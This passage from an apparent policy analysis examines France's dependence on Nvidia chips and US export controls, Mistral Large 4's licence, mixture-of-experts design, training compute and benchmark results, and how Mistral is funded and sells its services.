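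Chips wear out, but fairly slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days, a rate of about 9 faults per 100 GPUs a year. Many such faults disappear after a restart, so fewer GPUs should be lost permanently. Even if Mistral lost 9% of 18,000 GPUs every year and could not replace any, it would have more than 11,000 left after five years.

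The operator would also lose updates to Nvidia's software. Existing models would still run on the old versions, but new security flaws would go unpatched, and new models would eventually need features the old software lacks.

Without new chips, falling behind would be a bigger problem for French sites than breakdowns. If new chips double the arithmetic per unit of electricity every two years, a site that cannot upgrade would, after four years, do a quarter as much arithmetic with the same electricity as a foreign competitor with the latest chips. It could still summarise documents for a ministry, but training competitive models would become steadily harder. Mistral's expansion from 44 MW to 200 MW would stop at once, because it needs tens of thousands of GPUs that have not yet arrived.

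French operators could therefore probably keep existing services running for about five years, but developers might stay competitive in training for only one or two. That is far longer than the few hours Anthropic took to disable its models, and it would give governments time to negotiate. They would need to reach an agreement early in that period for France to keep training competitive models.

### ASML as Europe's leverage

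Supporters of a European path also point out that America depends on Europe. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC and others use to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Europe could in theory withhold these machines if Washington withheld GPUs.

France does not control ASML's exports. The Dutch government decides on the company's export licences, and it would have to risk the country's most valuable company for the sake of French data centres. The US government also has power over ASML, which makes its machines' light sources in San Diego and relies on other American parts. Congress could increase that power through the Match Act, another of the measures that Chow reports on, which is meant to bring the export controls of allies such as the Netherlands into line with American ones.

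Withholding ASML's machines would also take time to have an effect, because TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already has, just as French GPUs would keep running without Nvidia. Withdrawing ASML's engineers and spare parts would hurt sooner, but it would reduce the world's supply of advanced chips, including those that France wants to buy. ASML makes a general American embargo on Europe less likely, because both sides would suffer badly, but it would be little help to France in a narrower dispute, such as one over a single customer or a licence condition.

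### AMD, Groq and European chips

AMD is the most obvious substitute, and French public research already uses its chips. Adastra, a supercomputer in Montpellier, runs on AMD GPUs, and so will Alice Recoque, a much larger machine planned for Bruyères-le-Châtel. Having AMD as a second supplier lets French buyers negotiate on price and protect themselves against a crisis at Nvidia. But AMD is also American and falls under the same export rules, so buying from it does not reduce Washington's control over France's supply.

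Huawei sells AI chips that, at least in practice, do not depend on American approval. But in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. A French company with American customers or investors would be taking a serious legal risk by using them.

European designs are further behind. VSORA, near Paris, is developing an inference chip, and SiPearl, also French, designs general-purpose processors for supercomputers. No European company yet offers a practical replacement for Nvidia's GPUs in training large models, though inference is an easier market to enter.

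A chip designed in France would still be subject to American law, because its makers would probably use American design software and a factory in Taiwan. US rules require the factory to presume that certain advanced chips fall under export controls unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status or other conditions are met. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule leaves factories fewer ways to overcome this presumption. A French start-up might therefore need approval from Washington before TSMC could treat its chip like one from an established designer.

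Promising competitors can also develop close ties to Nvidia. Groq, an American company, designed chips that run language models very quickly. LeMagIT's *Antitrust : le rapprochement entre Groq et Nvidia remis en question* (2026) reports that after Nvidia hired Groq's executives, the US justice authorities began asking whether this was a disguised takeover. If French policymakers want an alternative to Nvidia to last, they will need to consider who could buy it or hire its staff.

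### What it costs to leave CUDA

CUDA is the main reason a good rival chip does not immediately replace Nvidia's. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, an open-source framework that also supports AMD's chips. To multiply two large tables of numbers, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program that specialists have tuned for a particular chip. Nvidia and its users have spent almost 20 years writing such kernels, along with tools to find errors and connect thousands of GPUs. Customers who move to AMD need equivalents for all the kernels and tools they use.

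For inference with a well-known open-weight model, most equivalents of Nvidia's software already exist, and a capable team might switch away from Nvidia in a few weeks. Switching is much harder for training, because developers often write their own kernels for a new model, and a small error in one can spoil weeks of work without causing an obvious failure.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Mistral assigned 30 engineers for a year to move its software from Nvidia to AMD chips. At €200,000 each, they would cost €6 million, less than 1% of Mistral's €722 million chip loan. If the AMD chips were 20% slower for the same price, Mistral would lose about €144 million worth of performance on a purchase of that size. For a large developer, performance therefore matters far more than the engineers' salaries, though a big enough discount from AMD could make up for slower chips. A small company with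 three engineers may not be able to spare anyone to try the move. AI models that write code should make the work cheaper over time.

French buyers could reduce the problem by keeping a small AMD cluster and regularly testing their most important models on it. This would cost a few percent of a large chip order, and in an emergency the engineers would at least know which of those models work on AMD chips. The state could require this testing for its own systems.

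### Vera Rubin systems from Angers

Bull, the French supercomputer maker that the state agreed to buy from Atos in 2025, will soon help produce Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs with the processors, cooling and connections they need. According to plans Nvidia mentioned around the VivaTech fair in June 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn will build the systems and do the first tests in the Czech Republic. Bull will then assemble, integrate and fully validate them at its factory in Angers.

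This gives French engineers experience with the most advanced AI hardware, which should make repairs faster and help Bull build systems around other chips later. People with French security clearance can check the finished racks in France for customers such as the armed forces. If Bull keeps a large stock of spare parts, which NVIDIA does not mention, French data centres could also keep running longer without deliveries from America.

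The arrangement leaves France just as dependent on the chips themselves. Nvidia will still design the GPUs and write their basic software, TSMC will make them, and US export law will still apply to them after they reach Europe. If Washington stopped deliveries, Bull could finish only the racks for which it already had GPUs. French politicians can fairly say that the racks are assembled in France, but not that they contain a French AI chip.

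### The French competition inquiry

While the French government works with Nvidia, the country's independent competition authority has been investigating the company for three years. In September 2023 investigators raided Nvidia's French offices as part of a broader inquiry into cloud computing, and the authority later opened a separate case against the company. In a 2024 study of generative AI, the authority warned that the industry depended on Nvidia's CUDA software and expressed concern about Nvidia's investments in specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

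On 9 July 2026 the authority's chief investigator, Umberto Berkani, told reporters, "We are nearing the end of the investigation", but gave no date for a decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). As of early December, the authority does not appear to have announced charges or a decision. On 4 December it and the economy ministry's competition directorate hosted a G7 meeting of competition authorities in Paris on the key inputs for AI. The announcement of the meeting does not mention the Nvidia case (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7*).

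When an investigation in France ends, the investigators can send the company formal charges. The company replies in writing and at a hearing, and then a separate board decides the case. These steps can easily take another year. The board can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, order it to change its conduct, or accept binding promises instead.

A change in Nvidia's conduct would help French buyers more than a fine. If the authority found that Nvidia had abused its position, it could forbid the company to favour customers who buy only its products, or require terms that make it easier to use CUDA programs on other chips. Either measure would make switching cheaper, though the most likely alternatives would still be American.

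## Open-weight models and how far Mistral Large 4 narrows the gap

France cannot replace Nvidia's chips soon, but it can choose which models run on them. In October Huang advised Europeans to narrow the gap with the United States by choosing open models. The best test of his advice so far is Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral trained in Europe on a few thousand GPUs and released for anyone to download.

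### What Mistral's licence allows

Large 4 is open-weight but not open source. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, modify it and use it in their business. Mistral wrote its own terms, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, by adapting the MIT licence, which is short and very permissive. The main change is that a company offering the model as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral, according to Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. ("Le Chonk", internet slang for a fat cat, is Mistral's nickname for the model.)

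That restriction alone rules out the label "open source" under the Open Source Initiative's definition, the most widely accepted one, which requires that people can use a system for any purpose. The definition also asks for training code and details of the data. Stefano Maffulli, who then led the initiative, told a VivaTech panel in 2025 that the origin of training data and the rights to it were the biggest remaining challenge, according to the initiative's *Open Source and the future of European AI sovereignty*.

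A model can have a permissive licence even if its training data is undisclosed. Mistral (2025) released its previous flagship, Large 3, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anybody use and modify the model or sell it as a service. Yet the European Open Source AI Index found no training code for Large 3 and no information about its training data. With Large 4, Mistral has taken back one of the freedoms it gave with Large 3. Mistral's *Modified MIT License*, which covers another of its models, is stricter still and gives no rights at all to companies with monthly revenue above $20 million.

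The new restriction hardly matters to a French ministry with its own GPUs. It matters more to Scaleway, which could sell access to Large 3 without permission but needs Mistral's agreement for Large 4. A customer who wants a second French supplier of the same model therefore depends on Mistral's consent, and a foreign company that bought Mistral would acquire that veto. But the restriction also prevents American cloud companies from reselling Large 4 without paying. Mistral needs revenue to keep publishing models, and this seems a fairly mild way to earn it.

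### Huang's argument for open models

Training is the expensive step, and with an open model somebody else has already paid for it. A European company can adapt the model with its own data for a tiny fraction of the training cost, then run it on machines it controls and pay only for hardware, electricity and staff. Europe can therefore use models close to the frontier long before it can match American spending. This is roughly Huang's argument, and Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, makes a similar argument for Nvidia's own open models, which now cover language, robotics, biology and quantum computing.

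The argument is good for users of AI. A French insurer loses little if its model is some months behind the best, and a model fine-tuned on its own claims files may handle claims better than a stronger general one. Open models also suit people who need to inspect what they use. Maier's example is Open Math OS, a workspace where mathematicians and AI agents work on shared projects. It runs only on open models, including Large 4, so that its users can examine them and keep control of their data.

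But a company that switches from Anthropic to an open model has to buy or rent chips for the computing that Anthropic used to supply. Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, against 75% in the United States, according to *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (McHugh, 2026). "The big bottleneck is compute," said Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the investment firm General Catalyst before Huang's Berlin speech. Free weights don't add computing capacity, and they increase European demand for GPUs.

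Huang also had a product for this, a small data centre in a box like a shipping container. He said it would cut setup time from months to days, but it will not shorten the wait for a large grid connection.

Nvidia has obvious reasons to want open models to spread. Basu (2026), in *I am giving you money!" Nvidia's CEO wants every country to build*, describes Huang's strategy as a bet that governments and institutions will want their own customised data centres running open models, at a time when the neoclouds that buy many of Nvidia's chips look financially shaky. In Berlin the company began offering its chips and open-weight models together as a "sovereign" package. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Google and Anthropic run many of their closed models on them, so Nvidia usually gains when a customer leaves Gemini for an open model in a local data centre. Nvidia's interest doesn't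 make Huang's argument wrong, but Basu's warning that countries seeking independence may end up more reliant on one American company follows directly from this strategy.

The argument is much weaker for building AI. Mistral's researchers can study the best Chinese models, but so can all their competitors, so nobody gains an advantage. Europe would also depend on other people continuing to publish. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, suggests Beijing might one day restrict exports of Chinese models. Stock has a competing product to sell, but Washington's order in June makes the idea hard to dismiss.

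American policy could change too. O'Brien (2026), in *Why the Nvidia scandal is bad news for Europe’s AI ambitions*, credits Huang with fighting attempts in Washington to restrict open-source AI and asks whether Europe has lost its most powerful ally. Nvidia's commercial interest in open models will outlast him, but his successor may not have as much influence in Washington.

### How a model can use 5% of its parameters

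Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. This design is called a mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through a large block of parameters in each layer. A mixture of experts replaces that block with many smaller ones, the "experts", and a router that picks a few of them for each token. According to Maier, Large 4's router picks four of 128 experts for each token, and a shared expert handles every token.

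Suppose the model is processing the word "contract" in a legal text. By the time it reaches a given layer, the word is a long list of numbers, *x*. The router multiplies *x* by a small table of its own parameters to get a score for each of the 128 experts and keeps the four with the highest scores. Those four each transform *x*, as does the shared expert, and the layer adds up the results:

output = *S*(*x*) + *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + *g*₃*E*₃(*x*) + *g*₄*E*₄(*x*)

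Here *S* is the shared expert, *E*₁ to *E*₄ are the chosen experts, and the weights *g* depend on their scores. The chosen experts may change from one token to the next and from one layer to the next. Training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model and usually includes a correction that spreads tokens among the experts, since otherwise a few would get nearly all of them. The name "expert" is a little misleading, because the experts rarely match subjects such as law or chemistry.

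The published numbers show where the parameters are. Let *e* be the size of one expert, added up over all layers, and *r* everything that works on every token. Maier gives 52 billion active parameters if the input and output layers count, which is why both 49 and 52 billion appear in the press. In billions:

- 128*e* + *r* = 1,050
- 4*e* + *r* = 52

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 124*e* = 998, so each expert has about 8 billion parameters and *r* is about 20 billion. The 128 experts hold about 98% of the model's parameters, and only one in 32 experts processes any given token.

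This saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token might need any of the experts and the operator has to keep them all loaded. Mistral also published a version with more coarsely rounded parameters, which runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 GPUs, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four B200s have roughly 750 gigabytes of memory, so this version probably uses about 4 bits per parameter, or about 525 gigabytes in total.

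At the $60,000 per chip implied by Mistral's loan, the four GPUs would cost $240,000, which a hospital group or a mid-sized bank could afford. The older GPUs at Jean Zay could hold about 120 copies in this format, twice as many as with 8 bits per parameter, but they are less well suited to running it.

### Estimating the training computation

Mistral has not published how much computation it used, but the total can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed they achieved in practice.

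| Factor | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3,800 GPUs | Mistral's figure, which some journalists round to 4,000 |
| Time | 60 days, or 5.2 million seconds | "Roughly two months", according to Franzen |
| Peak speed | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per GPU | Nvidia's rating for 16-bit arithmetic |
| Utilisation | 35% | A common level in large training runs |

The product is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and choosing between 3,800 and 4,000 chips changes it by only 5%. The error would be larger if "3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs" meant 3,800 modules with two GPUs each, but the power supply makes that unlikely. Stock told Nolan that the training cluster had 10 MW, which would leave 7,600 GPUs with 1.3 kW each, barely more than the chip alone draws.

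The last two factors are less certain. If Mistral did most of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on these chips, the total could be 3.4 × 10²⁵. If utilisation was only 20%, the total falls to 10²⁵. Utilisation that low is quite possible because a mixture-of-experts model moves a lot of data between chips.

A rule of thumb for checking this estimate is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With 49 billion active parameters, 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations would be enough for 58 trillion tokens. Developers of large open-weight models who publish their token counts have mostly reported between 15 and 40 trillion. Mistral may have used more data than usual because it trained the model on over 160 languages. More likely, the chips ran below 35% utilization or spent part of the two months on other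 work. At 40 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, so a range of 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ seems reasonable.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish comparable figures for their current models, so comparisons have to use older ones. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, about two to four times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. Large 4 is far more capable, which is a fair measure of how much training methods have improved in two years. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, released in July 2025, or 25 to 50 times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. The leading American companies have probably gone well beyond that since.

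Stock told Nolan that Mistral's cluster was "a fraction of what all the competitors use". This is almost certainly true for the American competitors but doubtful for the Chinese ones. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 older, slower GPUs, using roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Chinese developers have worked under American chip restrictions for years and learned to train models with less computing power, and Mistral may have partly followed their example.

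### From preview to release

Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October, although Nvidia's blog described it as private, and published the weights on 29 October. Between those dates, outside partners tested the model's cybersecurity abilities while Mistral continued reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to favour those that scored well. Even if Mistral used the whole cluster for those three weeks, this would have added at most about a third to the chip time of the original two months.

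The biggest improvement was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether an AI agent can complete programming and system tasks by typing commands in a terminal. The other figures in the table come from *Mistral*, a page on the company's models by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests, from spreadsheets and documents to physics.

| Measure | Preview | Released model |
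|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 28% | 41% |
| Intelligence Index | 25 | 26 |
| Cost per index task | $4.21 | $2.06 |
| Time per index task | 24.9 minutes | 15.0 minutes |

The model got much better at terminal work and much cheaper to use, but hardly more capable overall. The index includes a slightly newer version of Terminal-Bench. If the nine tests counted equally, a gain of 13 points on that one would raise the index by 1.4 points, which is more than the whole rise. Rounding and unequal weights make this calculation rough, but it suggests that scores on the other eight barely changed on average. That would not be surprising, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can by running a program's tests.

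Some of the 13 points may also come from the test setup. In its October preview post, Mistral attributed the 28% to private testing by Artificial Analysis, but in a chart three weeks later it labelled the same score as self-reported. Agent scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Franzen found that the public ranking for DeepSWE, another coding test on which Mistral reported a narrow lead, looked different when it used each model's best published setup.

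On Terminal-Bench, the released model scored 41%, one point above GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 31% and Kimi K3 21%, while the American open-weight models Muse Spark Open and Beam 1.0 scored 6% and 3%. The one-point lead means little, because on a test with 100 tasks, chance alone would typically move a score of 41% by about five points. The gap to the closed models is too large for chance to explain, since Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Nolan.

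### Who leads on coding?

Artificial Analysis also publishes a Coding Agent Index, but accounts conflict over which open model leads it. Nolan reports that Mistral claimed a narrow first place, but Mistral's own release post gives Large 4 a score of 48% and describes it as "effectively tied with the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3". That wording puts GLM-5.3 slightly ahead, and a company has no reason to understate its own result. Artificial Analysis's page on Mistral doesn't resolve the conflict because it covers only the general index.

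The preview scored higher on the coding index than the finished model. Mistral reported 49.8% on 6 October, which is the average of its results on three tests: 61.7%, 59.4% and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench. If the Terminal-Bench score rose to 41% and the index still fell to 48%, the average of the other two must have dropped by about nine points. Three weeks of training aimed at coding is unlikely to have made the model that much worse at coding. Artificial Analysis probably changed the tests or how it ran them, in which case the two index scores are not comparable.

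Mistral's first place looks a little more solid on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test by the coding company Cognition that measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the agent's changes. Large 4 scored 19.7%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 19.3% and GLM-5.3 17.8%, so even the best open model failed about four times in five.

Mistral also had the company Surge AI run two blind comparisons, in which the raters did not know which model had written the code. In the first, professional annotators marked each answer from 1 to 5. The preview of Large 4 averaged 3.74, behind Claude Opus 5 at 4.22 but ahead of GLM-5.3 at 3.60, Kimi K3 at 3.59 and the older GLM-5.2 at 3.40. In the second, which tested the released model, raters chose the better of two answers shown side by side. They preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 on 64% of the prompts, to Kimi K3 on 64% and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 56%, but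 to Claude Opus 5.5 on only 22%.

On the Elo scale used in chess, a 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of 100 points and a 22% win rate to a deficit of 220, so Large 4 trailed Anthropic's Opus 5.5 by more than twice as much as it led the best-known Chinese model. Hiding the models' names prevents raters from favouring a brand, but the company paying for the comparison can still choose prompts that suit its model. The loss to Opus 5.5 is therefore more convincing than the wins.

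Large 4 looks weakest on the general index, where it is tenth of 23 models by Maier's count. Maier also notes that Mistral's own model card places it behind the leading Chinese open models. It is still a very large advance for Mistral, whose next best model, Medium 3.5, scores 5 on the same index.

### Is it cheap to use?

Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, according to Maier. Cost per task is a better guide than price per token, since some models write ten times as much as others before they answer. Nolan reports that Artificial Analysis found the preview more than four times as expensive per task as open models of similar ability, which would put those models at about $1 or less per task. The released version costs half as much as the preview, but it is still about twice as expensive as those models if their prices haven't changed.

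Users can reduce the cost to $1.41 by choosing the medium reasoning mode, which lowers the model's index score from 26 to 23. The comparison is more favourable for coding, where Mistral reports that Large 4 uses 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3. A company that runs the model on its own GPUs can therefore serve nearly twice as many coding requests as it could with GLM-5.3 on the same machines, if each token takes about equally long.

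Huang's claim that open models cost less applies more to Chinese models than to Large 4. A French customer who wants a model from a European developer currently pays extra for it.

### What 3,800 chips were enough for

The final training run was surprisingly cheap. It took about 5.5 million GPU-hours, which would cost $16 million at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. A 10 MW cluster running at full power for two months uses 14.4 gigawatt-hours of electricity, costing less than €1 million at €60 per megawatt-hour. Buying 3,800 GPUs at $60,000 each costs $228 million, but the owner can reuse them for the next model. Many countries and quite a few companies could afford all this.

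Far fewer could have produced Large 4 with it. Lample's science team has grown from three people to about 300, Franzen reports, and had spent three years training weaker models. A developer also runs many experiments before the main run, which can use more computing than the run itself. Lample's team could draw on published methods that had often been expensive for others to develop, including much of what engineers know about mixtures of experts. Mistral says it trained Large 4 "from scratch", which means it did not start from another company's parameters. This does not rule out training data that included text written by stronger models, a common and cheap way to improve a weaker one.

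Large 4 is therefore good evidence that a developer with little computing power can follow the leaders at a modest distance, and that following has become much cheaper, but it is not evidence that such a developer can lead. The leaders have to find out which methods work at a scale nobody has tried, and they use most of their chips for that research and for serving customers. Mistral also has to serve customers, and it ran the preview on the infrastructure it had used for training, so every GPU used to serve them is unavailable to its researchers.

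A French model that is only modestly behind the American ones is very useful to a French user worried about another order from Washington. In June, the domestic fallback was far behind the American models. Raters now prefer the best French model's code to Anthropic's about one time in five. But GLM-5.3 offers much the same protection, often for less money.

Mistral's next large model should show how much of the remaining gap comes from a lack of computing power. Lample says bigger models are coming and expects better results as the company's training capacity grows. With 18,000 GPUs for two months, and the same assumptions as before, Mistral could use about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly five times the estimate for Large 4 but still only a sixth of what Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4. If that model comes close to the American leaders of its day, chips were the main thing Mistral lacked, and the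 pledged data centres matter even more than they seem to now. If it stays as far behind as Large 4, France will need to look harder at data, experience and the number of researchers, which Nvidia's hardware cannot provide.

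## Who buys and who funds French AI

Mistral needs money to buy more chips and train a stronger model. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, it usually cannot charge for the best models on the market, so it sells customers control over the model, the data and the machines. *Mistral AI* (Szczepanski, 2026) describes this as turning a technical weakness into a commercial advantage.

Suppose an American model would save a French bank €10 million a year and Mistral's would save it €8 million. The bank should choose Mistral if it would pay more than €2 million a year to avoid a sudden cut-off or foreign access to its files. Mistral's market therefore shrinks when American models' lead grows, and expands when Washington frightens European customers, as it did in June. But a Chinese open-weight model on the bank's own servers offers much of the same control, so Mistral also has to sell things customers can't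 download for free.

### Models, machines and engineers

In May 2026, Arthur Mensch explained Mistral's business under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Some customers install Mistral's software on their own machines. They pay for the GPUs themselves and pay Mistral a licence fee, plus the cost of engineers who adapt the system to their work. Others send requests to machines that Mistral runs and pay by the token. For one model, Mensch gave a price of €1 per million input tokens and €3 per million output tokens.

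In August, Mistral AI (2026) wrote that most customers still ran its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. Those customers already have most of the control Mistral advertises. For hosted models, Mistral now lets customers choose between processing in Europe and the United States, although some data may go to subcontractors outside the chosen region. A customer with strict secrecy rules would need to read the list of subcontractors before relying on that choice.

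Mistral also sells tools for building AI agents and for training custom models on a company's own data. According to Forbes, Mensch also offers to send engineers to set up and run the technology. This service is probably the hardest part of the business for a Chinese developer to copy in Europe. It is also slow to expand, because each large customer needs people who understand its factories or claims department, and Mistral had about 1,000 employees in May.

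### Selling computing before it exists

Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that 1 GW of AI computing costs about $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, and can bring in about $20 billion a year. At that price, the €3 billion that Mistral raised in September would pay for less than 70 MW. Mistral's target is 1 GW, so most of the money has to come from lenders and customers.

European Compute Units, Mistral's five-year advance sales of computing, are meant to let the company show a customer's commitment to a bank, borrow against it and order chips. Once the site is running, the customer can use its share for inference, for training or for adapting models. In May, before the units existed, Mensch explained that a company that knows who will buy its tokens can raise debt and build faster than its competitors.

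By his figures, a 100 MW site costs $1 billion a year and earns $2 billion when full, so Mistral would break even if customers committed to buying half the output. If the market price of computing halved, Mistral would have to sell all of it to break even. Customers who had agreed to a fixed price would bear that risk instead of Mistral. They can switch to another company's open model on the same machines, but they are tied to Mistral's hardware for five years. That fits poorly with Mistral's promise that customers will never be locked into one vendor's pricing or availability.

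Like ASML, some of the other first buyers have a financial interest in Mistral's success. CMA CGM invested in the company in 2023, and Caisse des Dépôts owns about half of Bpifrance, which is both a shareholder in Mistral and a lender to it. Amadeus, Capgemini and the software company Factory, another buyer that TechCentral.ie lists, do not seem to own part of Mistral, so their commitments are better evidence of demand.

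The plan depends on demand growing very quickly. Mistral spends the equivalent of 10% of its payroll on AI, and Mensch expects all of Europe to do the same within three or four years, at a cost of about €1 trillion a year. Later in the same hearing he put the revenue at 8 trillion a year, which is more than two-fifths of the EU's economic output. Mistral is an AI developer, so its spending is a poor guide to what a hospital or a building firm will spend. A customer signing a five-year contract should assume much less demand than either figure implies.

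### The September round

Mistral raised the €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, including the new cash. Without that cash, investors valued the company at about €18 billion, some 54% more than the €11.7 billion valuation from the previous round a year earlier. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the valuation nearly doubled, but that comparison includes the new cash.

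Mistral AI named 23 investors in the round. The table sorts them by where they are based.

| Base | Private investors | Publicly owned or backed investors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | a16z, Advent, BlackRock, General Catalyst, Hillspire, Lightspeed, Nvidia, PSG Equity, Salesforce Ventures | None |
| France | BNP Paribas, Carmignac, Eurazeo, Korelya Capital | Bpifrance |
| Rest of Europe | ASML, Phoenix Court | Belfius (Belgium), Luxembourg, Scaleup Europe Fund |
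| South Korea | Samsung Electronics | None |
| Several countries | DST Global, Headline, Index Ventures | None |

Americans are the largest group of investors by number, but the breakdown by amount invested could be quite different. The two co-leads are PSG, which is based in Boston, and the Scaleup Europe Fund. The European Commission set up the fund, which has about €5 billion, so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad.

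Samsung did not disclose how much it invested in Mistral, according to MLex's *Samsung invests in Mistral AI, adopts its AI systems for chipmaking* (2026). Before the deal, Entrepreneur's *Samsung’s Mistral Talks Could Give Europe’s AI Push a Powerful Chip Backer* reported talks about nearly €1 billion, which would buy a little under 5% at the final valuation. Samsung also has industrial reasons to invest. It plans to use Mistral's AI in chip manufacturing, and the two had discussed cooperation on memory chips in Seoul in April, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung, Mistral AI discuss cooperation in AI memory sector* (2026). Samsung sells memory for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, which Mistral is about to install, so a small part of Samsung's investment may return to it through Nvidia.

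### Who controls Mistral?

Mistral and Samsung did not disclose the split of voting rights when they announced the round. ASML's stake is the best documented. It bought about 11% in 2025 and received a seat on Mistral's strategic committee. The September round would have reduced that stake to between 9% and 10% had ASML not taken part again.

When asked whether Americans could buy Mistral, Mensch said that venture capital funds held less than 30% of it. He evidently meant mainly American funds, since he regretted that no European ones had been available. He also said that Mistral turns down takeover offers and wants to go public one day.

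Mensch's figure of 30% for non-EU holdings can be roughly compared with the 39% limit on non-EU shareholders in SecNumCloud, the French security certificate. New shares from the September round make up about 14% of Mistral, so a 30% holding would have shrunk to just under 26%. If non-EU investors had bought the entire round, they would now hold 40%. The actual share could be lower because EU investors bought some of the round, or higher because Mensch's figure apparently left out corporate shareholders such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Mistral could therefore be on either side of the limit, and another large round led from outside the EU would probably push it over.

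The founders, staff and European investors together probably still own a majority of Mistral. French law adds some protection, because the economy minister can block a non-European investor from taking control of a company doing sensitive work on AI, or from acquiring more than a quarter of its votes. But a minister who did so would have to help find the money elsewhere, and Mensch complained that Europe had no funds able to provide it.

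### Comparing Mistral's revenue with Anthropic's

Mensch told CNBC that Mistral was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026 and that he expected to beat that figure, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026). Companies usually calculate annual recurring revenue by multiplying the latest month's revenue from subscriptions and other repeat business by twelve, so Mistral could reach $1 billion by earning about $83 million from such business in December. If its monthly revenue rose evenly to that level from, say, $40 million in January, it would earn only about $740 million over the year.

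Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). This figure comes from a securities filing and counts all sales in those three months, including any that may not recur. It equals a yearly rate of $68 billion, or 68 times Mistral's target. The comparison favors Mistral, because its target is a forecast for December, while Anthropic's quarter ended in September.

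Investors nevertheless value the two companies at similar multiples of revenue. At about $24 billion, Mistral is worth 24 times its target for recurring revenue. The French Tech Journal reports that Anthropic's stock market listing could value it at up to $2 trillion, or 29 times its annualized revenue. Mistral's investors don't seem to be paying extra for sovereignty, but they are counting on very fast growth from a much weaker position.

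Mistral almost certainly loses money. Mensch put its 2026 research and development budget at 1 billion, which is probably more than its revenue for the year, and that excludes the cost of serving customers. The September funding would cover three years of research at that rate if Mistral spent none of it on data centres.

Mistral could not support itself on French sales alone. In May, about 30% of its revenue came from France, about 45% from the rest of Europe and about 25% from elsewhere. By September, growth was strongest in Asia and North America. Mistral also sells AI sovereignty to governments outside Europe, and Mistral AI's *Mistral x HUMAIN* (2026) announced a collaboration to develop it in Saudi Arabia.

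### Microsoft as a customer

In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, Dastin reported for Reuters in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. Microsoft, already a shareholder, received no new stake and did not invest in the September funding round. The exact sum, the duration and the share of capacity set aside for Microsoft are not public.

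According to Microsoft and Mistral (2026), Mistral will install thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, and Microsoft will use part of the capacity for its own cloud services. Microsoft will also offer Mistral's models to its customers, and the two companies will look for business together. Some customers will be able to run the models on Microsoft software in their own buildings, without an outside connection.

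The objection is that Mistral built its data centres to give Europeans an alternative to American cloud companies and is now renting them to one. A hypothetical $3 billion deal over five years would be worth $600 million a year. On Mensch's cost and revenue figures, that would pay for between 30 and 60 MW, about the size of Mistral's whole site south of Paris. In May Mensch had warned the Assemblée nationale that American companies would take up Europe's spare electricity before European ones could use it.

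Mistral can argue that its deal with Microsoft helps pay for data centres in France that it could not afford to build alone. Mistral operates the machines, so if Washington ordered Microsoft to stop serving Europe, Mistral would keep the GPUs and could offer them to French customers. France would not have that option with a data centre in Paris owned by an American company. But Mistral would immediately lose Microsoft's payments, and would still have to repay any bank that had lent against them.

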